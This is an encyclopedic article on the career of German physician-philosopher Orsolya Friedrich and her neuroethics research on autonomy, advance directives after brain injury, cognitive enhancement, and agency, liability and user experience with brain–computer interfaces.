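# Orsolya Friedrich: career and work in neuroethics and the philosophy of technology

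## Training, posts and collaborators

Orsolya Friedrich is a German physician and philosopher who works on medical ethics, neuroethics and the philosophy of technology. Neuroethics is the study of the ethical questions that neuroscience and its applications raise, and of what neuroscience implies for ethics. It covers practical questions, such as whether a patient can consent to a brain implant, and more theoretical ones, such as whether findings about the brain should change how people think about responsibility. Much of Friedrich's writing is about neurotechnology, which she understands as any biomedical technology that interacts with the brain, from drugs and scanners to implants. She is mainly concerned with how it affects autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act for reasons of their own, though philosophers disagree about what that capacity requires.

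Friedrich has been professor of History and Ethics of Medicine at the University of Cologne since 15 January 2026, according to the university's *Professorships* page. Her post is graded W3, the highest grade for professors in Germany.

### The Cologne chair

The University of Cologne advertised the chair in 2023, seeking a professor to research and teach the subject and to head its Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. It wanted the new professor to work closely with the hospital's clinics, serve on the medical faculty's ethics committee and take part in the hospital's ethics consultation service. The normal teaching load is nine hours a week in term, and the teaching of medical students includes medical terminology. The advertisement doesn't show which of these duties Friedrich has carried out.

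Applicants needed excellent knowledge of medical history and medical ethics, and a habilitation or equivalent achievements. A licence to practise medicine was preferred. The habilitation is the German post-doctoral qualification for a professorship, earned with a thesis or a set of papers. Friedrich had the licence and a habilitation thesis. Medical history seems newer to her, since almost all the work she published at her previous university is philosophy and ethics.

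Applications for the chair closed in April 2023, and the new professor started two years and nine months later. The University of Cologne had last filled the chair in October 2014, with Heiner Fangerau.

Friedrich is no longer at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany's only state distance-learning university, though some older web pages still place her there. The university's *Institute of Philosophy* page, for example, lists her as head of the institute and of its department for the philosophy of medicine and technology. Esther Braun, a physician who has been writing a philosophy doctorate at Oxford, has been acting holder of the Hagen chair since 2026, according to the university's *Dr. Esther Braun* page. Braun has published mainly on psychiatric ethics, including coercion, assisted suicide and advance directives, in which people state which treatments they want or refuse if they later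 cannot decide.

Hagen began looking for a permanent successor within a week of Friedrich's start in Cologne. On 21 January 2026 the faculty council voted unanimously to advertise the post as a tenure-track junior professorship starting in October 2026. According to the minutes, *Protokoll für den Öffentlichen Teil der 421. Sitzung des Fakultätsrates* (2026), the person appointed will run Hagen's continuing-education master's degree and certificate course in medical ethics.

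### From Munich to Hagen

Friedrich studied medicine and philosophy from 1996 to 2006. She received her medical licence from the government of Upper Bavaria in 2004. From 2004 to 2008 she held a doctoral scholarship, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), at the Interfaculty Centre for Ethics in the Sciences in Tübingen. The dates of her early career come from a one-page CV, LMU Munich's *Dr. Dr. Orsolya Friedrich*.

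Friedrich earned both of her doctorates at LMU Munich, one in medicine in 2008, with D. Rujescu as first supervisor, and one in philosophy in 2010 under W. Vossenkuhl. Her philosophy thesis examined what the findings of neuroscience imply for the understanding of personality, according to LMU Munich's *Dr.med. Dr.phil. Orsolya Friedrich*. She therefore came to neuroethics through a theoretical question and worked on particular devices later.

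From 2008 to 2010 Friedrich was a teaching and research assistant at one of LMU's philosophy chairs, and in the winter of 2010 she began lecturing in philosophy there. From 2009 to 2011 she also worked at the Jülich Research Centre, a large national laboratory in western Germany, in a unit for ethics in the neurosciences within its institute of neuroscience and medicine.

In May 2011 she joined LMU's Institute of Ethics, History and Theory of Medicine as a research associate. She was based there for eight years, during which she led her project on brain–computer interfaces. In 2019 she submitted her habilitation thesis at LMU on autonomy, which it treats as more than one ability.

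Friedrich moved to Hagen in May 2019 as a junior professor, the entry rank for professors in Germany. LMU Munich's *Orsolya Friedrich* gives her title there as professor of medical ethics, and her department later took the broader name of philosophy of medicine and technology. She was still a junior professor in July 2021, when she gave a public talk on what happens when the psyche, data and algorithms interact (Bielefeld University, *Besetzung der Universitätsprofessur für Ethik der Medizin (W3)*, 2021). By April 2024, a list of photo credits called her a full university professor (FernUniversität in Hagen, 2024), so she was promoted between those two dates.

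At Hagen she did a good deal of editing and organised events. She and Claudia Bozzaro edited *Philosophie der Medizin* (2021), a collection on the philosophy of medicine. A journal issue on artificial intelligence in medicine and nursing followed in 2023, as did a volume on epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower, for example by unfairly discounting their account of themselves. From November 2020 her department listed a series of public evenings on technology. The early ones focused on topics close to medicine, such as medical imaging, surgical and care robots, neurotechnology and psychotherapy. Later ones covered military robots, self-tracking and who counts as the author of a text that ChatGPT has produced.

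While at Hagen, Friedrich also visited the University of Oxford as a visitor in practical ethics. Her Oxford profile gives no dates for the stay, but it describes her as a professor at Hagen and head of a research group that began in 2019, which places the visit between that year and her move to Cologne. She planned to study human–machine interaction, or how people and technical systems influence each other, and its consequences for autonomy and epistemic injustice.

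### Ethics commissions

Outside neurotechnology, Friedrich has also advised on the handling of human embryos and cells derived from them. The Central Ethics Commission for Stem Cell Research, a national body, lists her as a full member for ethics in its annual report for 2024, the *22. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2025). The commission has nine full members and nine deputies, all unpaid. Five of the full members come from biology and medicine and four from ethics and theology. The other full member for ethics at the time was Sabine Salloch of Hannover Medical School.

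The commission reviews every application to import or use human embryonic stem cells in Germany. Under the Stem Cell Act of 2002, applicants must argue on scientific grounds that their research pursues important aims, that they have already answered their questions as far as possible by other means, such as animal cells, and that they can probably get the knowledge they seek only with human embryonic stem cells. The commission sends a written opinion to the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, which cannot issue a permit without one.

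In 2024 the commission supported all nine applications it considered. Three dealt with nerve cells or brain tissue. In one of these, researchers in Mainz wanted to grow brain organoids, small clusters of tissue that imitate parts of the developing brain, and test how anaesthetics affect them.

According to LMU Munich, Friedrich also became a deputy member, for ethics, of Bavaria's commission on preimplantation diagnostics in July 2018. Preimplantation diagnostics is the genetic testing of embryos from artificial fertilisation before their transfer to the womb. The University of Oxford says she has worked on "two national ethics committees", both connected with normative questions of early life. The stem-cell commission fits that description. The second committee is probably the Bavarian one, although it is a state body rather than a national one.

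### The brain–computer interface project

A brain–computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, without relying on the user's nerves and muscles. A paralysed person might use one to move a cursor or spell out words. BCIs raise ethical questions that an ordinary keyboard does not. For example, it is unclear whether a movement that a computer has worked out from someone's brain signals counts as that person's own action, or who is responsible when it goes wrong.

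At LMU, Friedrich was principal investigator of a project on the ethical, legal and social implications of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). The University of Oxford describes it as an international collaboration that also covered philosophical implications. The subject called for several disciplines. Philosophers of action study whether using a BCI counts as acting, lawyers consider whether the user is liable, and researchers have to ask patients and the public what they expect from the technology.

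Friedrich's closest collaborators in this work came from different fields. Ralf Jox, like Friedrich, is both a physician and an ethicist. He worked on the empirical research and was one of her co-authors on a survey in Germany about BCIs, published in 2021. In 2022 the two of them, with Marcello Ienca, Joseph Fins and Philipp Kellmeyer, proposed a framework for governing brain data. Christoph Bublitz is a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, and Eric Racine is a Canadian bioethicist who has long worked on neuroethics. Steffen Steinert, a philosopher of technology, wrote with Friedrich about what it means to act through a BCI.

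Andreas Wolkenstein worked at the same Munich institute as Friedrich, and LMU Munich lists him as a research associate there. His interests tend towards politics. He and Friedrich wrote a chapter on the philosophy and politics of neurotechnology, and they later wrote with others about how intelligent neurotechnology can be epistemically unjust.

Friedrich edited *(Clinical) Neurotechnology meets Artificial Intelligence: Philosophical, Ethical, Legal and Social Implications* (Springer, 2021) with four of these five colleagues, Wolkenstein, Bublitz, Jox and Racine. According to the publication list on the FernUniversität in Hagen's *Philosophy IV* page, Friedrich and her Munich colleague Wolkenstein wrote the opening chapter, on the ethical issues of neurotechnologies and AI, and the chapter on philosophy and politics, which looks at current and future research on BCIs.

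The title pairs the two subjects for a technical reason. Brain signals are noisy and differ from person to person, so a BCI needs software to work out what they mean, and that software is increasingly trained on data. Anyone who asks whether a BCI carries out what its user intended therefore also has to ask about the algorithm that interprets the signals. Friedrich's department lists a later two-day conference in Munich, in the summer of 2022, under nearly the same title as the book.

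### The Emmy Noether group

Friedrich's next large project widened the subject from BCIs to machines in general. In 2019 the DFG began funding her research group on "the phenomenon of interaction in human-machine interaction" through its Emmy Noether Programme, which pays for early-career researchers to lead a group. She took up her post in Hagen that May, and the group started work in the summer.

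According to the DFG's project record, the group's main objective was to conceptualise and evaluate interaction between people and machines, with particular attention to control, relation and information. Most of the cases were to come from medicine. The group worked closely with Friedrich's former institute at LMU Munich, and the university has continued to list her there as a visiting researcher.

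Her most regular co-authors in these years were Sebastian Schleidgen and Johanna Seifert, colleagues at Hagen's Institute of Philosophy. One or both of them wrote with her on social robots, self-tracking of the mind and AI in psychiatry, and in 2023 all three edited a German volume on human–machine interaction. They also wrote a 2023 article with Selin Gerlek and Galia Assadi on what "interaction" means in different disciplines. Elena Meidert was a research assistant in the group from September 2019 to February 2023, according to the FernUniversität in Hagen's *Elena Meidert* page. Wolkenstein, though still in Munich, kept working with Friedrich and Schleidgen. The three edited the volume on epistemic injustice and a collection of articles for the journal *Philosophy and Technology* on the information that passes between humans and machines.

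## Autonomy as more than one ability

Friedrich's 2013 book, *Persönlichkeit im Zeitalter der Neurowissenschaften*, is a critical analysis of neuroscientific interventions in personality, also the subject of her philosophy doctorate. Her *List of Publications* also includes chapters from 2013 and 2014 on personality change and deep brain stimulation (a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain), and on whether a change of personality is a reason to reject an intervention. She later turned from personality to autonomy.

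Her habilitation thesis, *Autonomie* (2019), brings together seven papers. Her main claim is that an idea of autonomy reduced to a single aspect, such as reasoning, is inadequate for judging neurotechnology. Friedrich describes three ways neurotechnology bears on autonomy. The first is through information, since a scan may reveal something about a patient's brain that affects how others should respect the patient's wishes. The second is through intervention, when a drug or a genetic change alters the abilities people need to make decisions. The third is through interaction, such as when someone acts through a BCI.

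Theories of autonomy differ on what counts as a gain or a loss on any of these routes. Procedural theories define autonomy by how people relate to their own desires and put no limits on what they choose. On Harry Frankfurt's account, the best known of these, people are autonomous when the desires they act on are the ones they want to act on. Kantian theories are stricter because they tie autonomy to moral principles that everyone could follow. Relational theories, such as Marina Oshana's, add conditions about a person's social circumstances. A man who lets a religious leader make all his decisions, and who on reflection wants to live that way, may well be autonomous on Frankfurt's account. He isn't on Oshana's, because someone else controls his life. Friedrich applies several of these theories to each technology and looks at where they disagree, without choosing one.

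### Awareness that doctors cannot see

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and breathe unaided but show no sign of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Doctors call this a vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, but not consistently. Both conditions are disorders of consciousness, unlike locked-in syndrome, in which the patient is fully aware but unable, or almost unable, to move.

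Doctors make these diagnoses mainly by watching how a patient behaves, so they can miss awareness in someone who cannot move. Researchers have tried to detect such awareness with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking around their home. In healthy people, the two tasks activate different areas of the brain. A patient who shows the same patterns at the right moments has probably understood and followed the instructions.

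In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues gave these tasks to 54 patients at hospitals in Cambridge and Liège. Five could change their brain activity at will. When retested at the bedside, three of the five showed some sign of awareness and two none. Four of the five came from a group of 23 patients in a vegetative state, according to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, an article on a related scanning technique.

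In 2024, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues published a much larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of 241 people who had no observable response to commands, 25% responded on fMRI or on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. NEJM Journal Watch called the study, with patients from six centres, the largest investigation of the phenomenon to date.

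The 25% is not an estimate for all such patients. Many took part because their families had heard of the study and contacted the researchers, the *Harvard Gazette* (2024) reported, and most hospitals cannot offer the test. A patient who doesn't respond in the scanner may also still be aware. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, a small study of ten patients and ten healthy volunteers, the tennis task failed to detect any of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and it missed one of the healthy volunteers.

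### Whether an advance directive still applies

Suppose a patient in this condition once wrote an advance directive refusing artificial nutrition. Most people would say that doctors should follow it. Some philosophers have questioned this with an argument about personal identity, which Friedrich calls the non-identity thesis. She cites work by Buchanan, DeGrazia and Furberg, who discuss the problem and reach differing conclusions. The argument runs as follows:

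1. A directive has moral authority because it extends its author's self-determination into the future.
2. Self-determination covers only a person's own life, so the author and the later patient must be the same person.
3. Being the same person over time requires psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, desires and intentions.
4. The brain injury has broken those chains.
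5. The patient is therefore not the author, and the directive has no authority over the patient's treatment.

Friedrich first replied in *Knowledge of Partial Awareness in Disorders of Consciousness*, published online in 2011 and in print in 2013. Friedrich points out that the third step depends on a contested theory. Other philosophers hold that a person persists as long as the same body, or enough of the same living brain, persists. On that view, the directive applies whether or not the patient is aware. If psychological continuity is what matters, a scan can make a difference, because signs of awareness would be evidence that the person who wrote the directive still exists. Such signs would therefore support the directive, even one that refuses feeding.

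Friedrich, Wolkenstein and colleagues develop this second possibility in *Do New Neuroimaging Findings Challenge the Ethical Basis of Advance Directives* (2018). A patient who imagines walking through her own home seems to be acting on an intention and drawing on a memory of the place. If researchers could establish this with certainty, there would be psychological continuity between the person who wrote the directive and the patient, and the fourth step would fail. The continuity can lapse, as it does in deep sleep, as long as the person has the potential to restore it.

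This reply works only for patients who respond. Three quarters of the people in Bodien's study did not, so the scans don't affect the strength of the non-identity argument for them. The 2018 paper also leaves open whether a directive's authority depends on identity, and which criterion of identity is correct. Friedrich goes further in her habilitation, writing that the two papers show the non-identity thesis to be conceptually unconvincing. That seems too strong, because they show only that the thesis fails on some theories of identity and that, on the others, scans may count against it for some patients.

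Friedrich also rejects the opposite conclusion, that doctors should set the directive aside if a scan shows awareness because the patient may have changed her mind. In the earlier paper, Friedrich argues that a directive based on self-determination loses its validity only if it rested on false assumptions or the patient has now made a new autonomous decision. Such a decision requires, among other things, that the patient understand her situation and the consequences, weigh reasons and communicate a preference. A brain response to her name demonstrates none of these abilities. Imagining tennis on request demonstrates more, but only that she can follow an instruction. Friedrich therefore holds that brain activity alone is not an expression of will, whichever conception of self-determination one adopts.

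The exception for false assumptions could cover many cases. Many people whose directives refuse treatment in a vegetative state presumably believe that they would experience nothing. If a scan suggests that a patient is aware, her directive may no longer fit the situation she had in mind. But awareness could also make the condition worse for her, and Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu have argued that it may strengthen the moral case against prolonging life. Friedrich thinks that scans reveal too little about a patient's well-being to settle such decisions. When there is no directive, though, she considers awareness clearly relevant, because relatives and doctors have to work out how the patient would have judged a life of being aware but unable to act.

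The hardest case for her account is a patient who can answer questions. Researchers can use the two imagery tasks as a code, with tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", and Friedrich and colleagues note that one patient has answered personal questions this way. Suppose a woman's directive refuses artificial nutrition, but she then answers several questions about her family correctly in the scanner. On a psychological theory of identity, this is good evidence that she is still the person who wrote the directive. If she then answers "yes" when doctors ask whether she wants them to continue feeding her, her answer conflicts with her directive.

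Friedrich's test is whether the patient can communicate sufficiently. If she can, her current decision replaces the directive. The doctors could check part of this by asking whether she knows where she is and what would happen without feeding, and by repeating the question in reverse on another day. But with a yes-or-no code, she can't give reasons or raise a question nobody has thought to ask. Friedrich's papers don't specify how much communication is enough. If the woman falls short, on a strict reading the directive still stands, and the doctors would stop feeding someone who had just signalled that she wanted to be fed. Few doctors would do that, and it would be hard to defend. Doctors could avoid this result by requiring less communication for a "yes" to continued treatment than for a "no", but that would need a justification other than autonomy, such as the fact that death is irreversible.

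### Whether better reasoning means more autonomy

The second route, intervention, led Friedrich into a dispute over neuroenhancement. Jürgen Habermas and others have objected that parents who alter an embryo's genes to improve a child's abilities violate the future child's autonomy, because the child has no say. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu reply in *Autonomy and Enhancement* (2013) that some enhancements would increase autonomy, so people who value autonomy should welcome them.

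To avoid relying on one disputed theory, they look for an "overlapping consensus", something all the main theories share, and find it in reasoning. By this they mean logical competence, comprehension and critical analysis. On Frankfurt's theory, for example, an addict who wants to be rid of her craving must first recognise that her desires conflict. On theories that define autonomy as following a life plan, people must compare plans and foresee consequences. The standard violations of autonomy also support this view, since deception, brainwashing and manipulation all interfere with a person's ability to think properly.

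Schaefer and colleagues also have some evidence. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people will give obviously wrong answers about the length of lines when others do, and follow-up studies found that more intelligent people were better at resisting this pressure. They admit that they know of no similar studies on deception. Perhaps their best argument is the comparison with education. Schools improve children's reasoning, partly so that children can run their own lives, and schooling begins before children can consent. Anyone who approves of this needs to explain why a safe biomedical method with the same effect would be wrong.

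Friedrich replied in a 2017 article with Johannes Pömsl, whose medical dissertation she helped to supervise. Pömsl's *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien* (2021) reprints the article. Friedrich and Pömsl accept that reasoning matters for autonomy, but they object to separating it from the theories that give it its role, a method they call "philosophical isolationism".

Pömsl and Friedrich mainly argue that once people are competent enough to make their own decisions, extra intelligence may do little to help them live by their own values. Raising someone above that threshold would increase their autonomy, but most people are above it already, and those below it often have dementia or a severe intellectual disability, which the proposed enhancements would seldom fix. The same addict serves as their example. She already knows that her desires conflict and which of them she wants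 to win, but she lacks control over her emotions and impulses, which a better grasp of logic won't give her.

Schaefer and colleagues had anticipated the threshold objection. They argue that if nearly everyone is already autonomous enough, deceiving an ordinary adult would hardly ever reduce her autonomy, which is implausible. Pömsl and Friedrich respond that this is irrelevant because, although deception may well reduce autonomy, it remains to be shown that enhancement would prevent it. They add that intelligence did not stop many Germans from conforming to the Nazi regime.

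Their other objection, drawn from relational theories, is that an intervention can improve reasoning while damaging something else that autonomy requires. For example, an employer might renew an analyst's contract only if she takes a daily drug that sharpens her thinking. With the drug, she understands her options better, makes fewer logical errors and spots weak arguments faster, so she improves on all three of the measures that Schaefer and colleagues use. But the threat of losing her job gives her employer influence over how her mind works. She has lost some of her freedom from controlling influence, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treat as a condition of autonomous action in their standard textbook on medical ethics.

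Schaefer and colleagues could reply that the employer is at fault, not the drug, and that the analyst would have gained autonomy had she chosen the drug freely. They claim only that better reasoning generally helps autonomy, not that it is sufficient for it. The examples of the analyst and the addict are weak evidence against that claim. To refute it, Pömsl and Friedrich would have to show that the other conditions of autonomy usually suffer when reasoning improves, or that gains above the threshold are usually worthless, and they offer no data on either. Their objection to the practical conclusion is stronger. Schaefer and colleagues suggest public funding and subsidies for autonomy enhancement, and justifying these requires checking how enhancement affects the other conditions as well as reasoning.

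Other philosophers have also challenged the proposal. Pömsl and Friedrich cite a 2016 critique by Levin, who thinks Schaefer and colleagues use uncontroversial claims, such as that deception is bad, to divert attention from their own controversial assumptions. *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, a 2021 article in *Bioethics*, revisits the argument and the place of relational autonomy in it.

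Friedrich's co-author Eric Racine has since given a fuller account of the parts of autonomy. *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a composite of six abilities: voluntariness, information, self-control, deliberation, authenticity and enactment. On this list, the analyst's deliberation has improved and her voluntariness has declined, but a doctor or regulator would still need a way to weigh these abilities against each other to judge whether she is more autonomous overall.

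## Acting through a brain–computer interface

Three of the seven papers in Friedrich's habilitation thesis deal with brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), the technology behind her third route, interaction. She starts with action, because an event must be someone's action to be an autonomous action. When a BCI moves a wheelchair, it isn't obvious that the person in it has acted.

In an active BCI, the user performs a mental task, most often imagining a movement. Imagining moving the right hand produces a different pattern of brain activity from imagining moving the left, and a computer can learn to tell the two patterns apart. A woman who can't move her arms or legs could use this to drive a wheelchair, imagining her right hand closing whenever she wants to turn right.

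A reactive BCI presents stimuli, such as letters flashing in turn on a screen, and the user focuses on the one she wants. About 300 milliseconds after it flashes, her brain produces a signal called the P300, which the computer uses to infer her choice. Locked-in patients have made pictures this way with a program called Brain Painting. A passive BCI requires no mental task. It monitors states such as drowsiness, workload or mood, and might make a computer game easier when the player seems frustrated.

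BCIs also differ in how much they leave to the machine. With process control, the wheelchair user gives a series of commands, such as right, right again and forward. With goal selection, she chooses "bathroom" and the chair drives there by itself. Goal selection is much less tiring, but it often works only in places with few options.

### Actions without a moving body

In *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2018), Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues apply the causal theory of action to BCIs. Philosophers also call this the standard theory because it is so widely held. On this theory, an event is an action if a person's mental states cause it in the right way and supply a reason for it. Most of its defenders think one of these states must be an intention, meaning a commitment to a plan.

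The wheelchair user meets these conditions. She intends to go to the window, knows that imagining the hand movement will turn the chair, and imagines it for that reason. Imagining the movement is itself a mental action. Turning the chair is a non-basic action, one that a person does by doing something else. Most people raise an arm directly, whereas someone with a BCI-controlled prosthetic arm raises it by imagining something. Users of reactive BCIs also meet the conditions, since directing one's attention is a mental action.

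The effects of a passive BCI don't count as the user's actions. Suppose a passive BCI dims the office lights whenever a worker's mood drops. Her mood causes the dimming, but she has formed no intention about the lights. Even if she switched the BCI on to get this effect, her action was switching it on.

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) disagrees about the wheelchair, arguing that present BCI-mediated behaviour fails the conditions for intentional physical action on both causal and non-causal theories. It takes the causal theory to be about bodily movements, a restriction Steinert and colleagues had already rejected. Donald Davidson, who founded the theory, identified actions with bodily movements, but on his account an event is an action because of how it was caused, so the body need not move. This answers an objection based only on the missing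 movement, but it doesn't show that a decoder connects the intention to the result "in the right way", which depends on how much the machine contributes. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Mind and Action* (2025), Drosselmeier explores how BCIs let people perform intentional actions seemingly by thought alone.

### Starting, steering and stopping

An old example shows why causes of the right kind aren't enough. Bob intends to shoot the sheriff, the thought makes him nervous, his finger cramps and the gun goes off. His intention caused the shot, but he had no control over it. Steinert and colleagues therefore distinguish executory control (starting a movement), guidance control (steering it once it is under way) and veto control (stopping it). They suggest that an action requires executory or guidance control, and that the power to stop a movement isn't enough. Applied to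 the two examples, their account gives these results:

| Device | Who starts the event | Who steers it | Can the user stop it? | Is it the user's action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair steered turn by turn | User | Partly the user | Usually | Yes |
| Wheelchair sent to a destination | User | Machine | If the design allows | Yes |
| Wheelchair that predicts destinations | Machine | Machine | If the design allows | No |
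| Mood monitor that dims the lights | Machine | Machine | If the design allows | No |

The predictive wheelchair is the hard case. Engineers hope its software will learn users' habits and spare them the effort of giving commands, for example by driving them to the kitchen at noon. The better this works, the fewer of the chair's movements are the user's actions. Steinert and colleagues accept this, and compare such movements to the gestures people make without noticing while they talk.

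Their verdict may be too strict. They also say it would be strange to deny that driving from Paris to Rome is an action, even though the driver changes gear and brakes without thinking. Presumably the driver's intention to reach Rome covers the whole trip. If so, when a woman switches on the predictive mode because she wants the chair to take her to lunch, her intention could also cover her whole trip to the kitchen.

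### The law's bodily movements

Criminal law is less flexible than philosophy about what counts as an act. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, defines an act as "a bodily movement", and German legal scholars use a similar definition. Taken literally, this means that someone who deliberately steers a robot into another person by BCI has not acted. Courts could treat a prosthetic arm as part of the user's body, but Steinert and colleagues think courts can't extend "bodily" to software or a machine in another room. A wheelchair falls in between because it carries the user's body but doesn't replace a limb.

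They propose that the law also count "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world". In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu also want a broader definition, and would treat BCI-mediated action mostly like any other, though they note some significant differences.

The proposal has a drawback, because the law has traditionally left people free to think what they like. BCI users would lose this protection for any thoughts that foreseeably set a device in motion. The wording could also cover people without a BCI. Steinert and colleagues give the example of a man who has sexual thoughts about a woman who somehow knows of them and is distressed, so that his thoughts have had an effect in the external world. They would hold people liable only for mental acts they can sufficiently control, and not for images that pop into their heads, but the man may well be able to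 control his thoughts. Limiting the definition to effects that a device produces by reading the brain would exclude him.

### Three abilities

Friedrich, Racine, Steinert, Pömsl and Jox examine autonomy in *An Analysis of the Impact of Brain-Computer Interfaces on Autonomy* (2018), reprinted in Pömsl's dissertation. They consider three abilities: using information to form reasons, carrying out intended actions, and realising intentions within particular relationships and contexts.

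They chose these abilities because many theories of autonomy share them. This approach resembles the "overlapping consensus" that Friedrich and Pömsl had criticised Schaefer and colleagues for using a year earlier, but the BCI paper examines three abilities instead of one and gives no overall verdict.

As for information, the wheelchair user learns which imagined movements have which effects, though this is perhaps no more important for her autonomy than knowing how to cut with a knife. A user could learn more from a mood monitor. In the paper's example, a woman has decided to keep up a friendship by writing regularly, and the monitor shows that her mood drops sharply each time she does. She might reconsider the friendship, or the readings might just confuse her. A system that stores such data could also harm her ability to form reasons. If her phone offered only websites that suited her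 current mental state, she would be choosing without knowing what had been left out.

The problem with the second ability arises between the command and the result. People normally adjust their movements as they go, often in response to emotions they barely notice. Someone swinging a fist at a burglar can pull back on recognising a friend. To do the same, a BCI user has to stop one mental task and start another, which may take too long. The authors also see a possible benefit. If the wheelchair user selects "home" to leave a party early because she has to work the next day, a later wish to stay won't slow the chair down. In this way, the BCI might help people overcome akrasia, or acting against their own better judgement.

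The harm and the benefit both arise because the chair does not respond to the user's second thoughts, whether they are temptations or good reasons to stop. A quick stop command would protect the friend in the doorway, but it would also let the user go back to the party.

A mood monitor could help with control by warning its user, for example before she sends an angry email to her boss or when she starts to crave an addictive substance. The authors admit that an addict might do better by keeping the substance out of the house, and that BCIs can't yet measure emotions precisely.

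BCIs most obviously help with the third ability. A patient who can communicate again, or visit a friend without a helper, can pursue her aims among other people. But a learning algorithm may also influence her, and she can't ask it for an explanation or draw on a lifetime of dealing with people, as she could if a person tried to influence her. For the mood monitor, it matters most who else sees the readings. An employer who used them to judge staff would put the staff under pressure even if every reading were correct.

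### Who pays for the accident

Suppose the wheelchair hits a pedestrian. In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2018), Bublitz, Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich reject, for most cases, some authors' argument that BCI users lack the control that responsibility requires and that nobody is therefore responsible for the harm (a "responsibility gap"). According to a summary from INTERFACES, the research project behind these papers, they hold that the user will usually be responsible, even if a computer was controlling the chair using a self-learning algorithm. In their view, using a machine that may foreseeably do unforeseeable things is enough for negligence. In tort law, which governs compensation, they favour strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove fault.

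Even if steering a chair by BCI is not an act in criminal law, a court can look at the user's earlier decision to use the chair or her failure to stop it. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* lists both among the grounds on which Bublitz and colleagues would hold users liable, along with harmful actions performed with the BCI.

If the chair's log shows a command to turn left and the user insists she was imagining a right turn, it may be impossible to establish whether she or the software started the turn. The pedestrian still gets compensation under strict liability, but that doesn't help a criminal court decide whether the user meant to hit him.

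Other authors would hold users less responsible. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017), in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, report that some ethicists compare the user to a driver or dog-owner, while others treat unintended actions as a flaw in the device. In a survey they cite, most BCI researchers held the user responsible. Schönau proposes making liability depend on how much control each type of BCI gives its user. Davidoff questions whether users should be held responsible at all for output that doesn't reflect their brain state, since a BCI records so little of the brain's activity.

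Schönau's scheme seems fairer to someone whose chair steers itself, though the pedestrian's injuries are the same either way. Strict liability is also a heavy burden on people who have no other way to get around. Bublitz and colleagues draw on the UN disability convention and suggest reconsidering liability for negligence when a BCI restores a lost ability. Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, argues that philosophical and scientific work on BCI control can help courts decide which risks were reasonably foreseeable.

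### Reading and changing moods

In *Wired Emotions* (2019), Steinert and Friedrich discuss affective BCIs, which detect or stimulate emotions and moods. They distinguish the problems these devices share with other neurotechnology from those specific to affective BCIs.

In the earlier example, a device that stimulates the brain could lift the woman's mood as she writes to her friend, instead of showing her that writing makes her miserable. She would lose the information that might have made her reconsider, and she could hardly tell whether she now enjoyed the friendship or only the stimulation. Someone with severe depression might still want such a device very much. Researchers currently aim to combine reading and influencing brain activity. The two ideally go hand in hand, according to *Pacemakers for the Brain* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' interview with Pascal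 Fries.

Authors differ on how much influence is too much. In a 2017 discussion of brain stimulation for psychiatric patients, Goering and colleagues identified a limit at complete manipulation, in which the machine controls all of a person's behaviour. Friedrich and her co-authors worry about lesser influence too, such as a system that quietly narrows someone's options. Bublitz has since taken a stricter position for healthy people. He and Philipp Kellmeyer support a moratorium on non-medical implants until researchers sufficiently understand their effects on the mind, according to heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface*.

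### What users and the public think

Friedrich's group also reviewed studies of BCIs that used social research methods. For *Using brain-computer interfaces* (2019), Kögel, Schmid and colleagues searched six databases up to May 2017 and found 73 relevant publications, of which 45 were quantitative, ten qualitative and 18 mixed. Fifty-eight involved people who had used a BCI, but only five included caregivers or relatives. Most researchers had asked whether the devices worked well and were comfortable, but they had seldom asked in any depth how using one affected people's view of themselves.

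The group then interviewed nine people with physical impairments, aged 24 to 77, who had taken part in BCI experiments. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports that eight had managed to operate a BCI, two of them with implanted electrodes. The eight generally felt that they were the ones acting, as long as the output matched what they intended. One said that his commands worked about 95% of the time and that he was still the active one when they failed. Some users blamed errors on their own concentration, and others blamed the equipment.

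These reports don't establish who was in control. In an experiment by Vlek and colleagues, cited by Steinert and colleagues, participants rated their control over a virtual hand highly even though the BCI didn't work at all. The sample behind the reports was also small, and because the group found most participants through research teams and other users, the sample probably included few people who had given up on BCIs in frustration. Even so, only a few of the people in it saw a BCI as a real alternative to the technology they already used.

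Interviews with BCI users complicate the idea that the devices could help people resist their impulses. Users said that strong feelings spoiled their commands, and one, Rudi, explained, "You completely have to be dead inside." Emotions may have no effect on a wheelchair already heading to a chosen destination, but a wheelchair that needs a new command at every corner won't respond properly if its user is upset. The interviews provide no evidence about mood monitors, because the study excluded passive BCIs.

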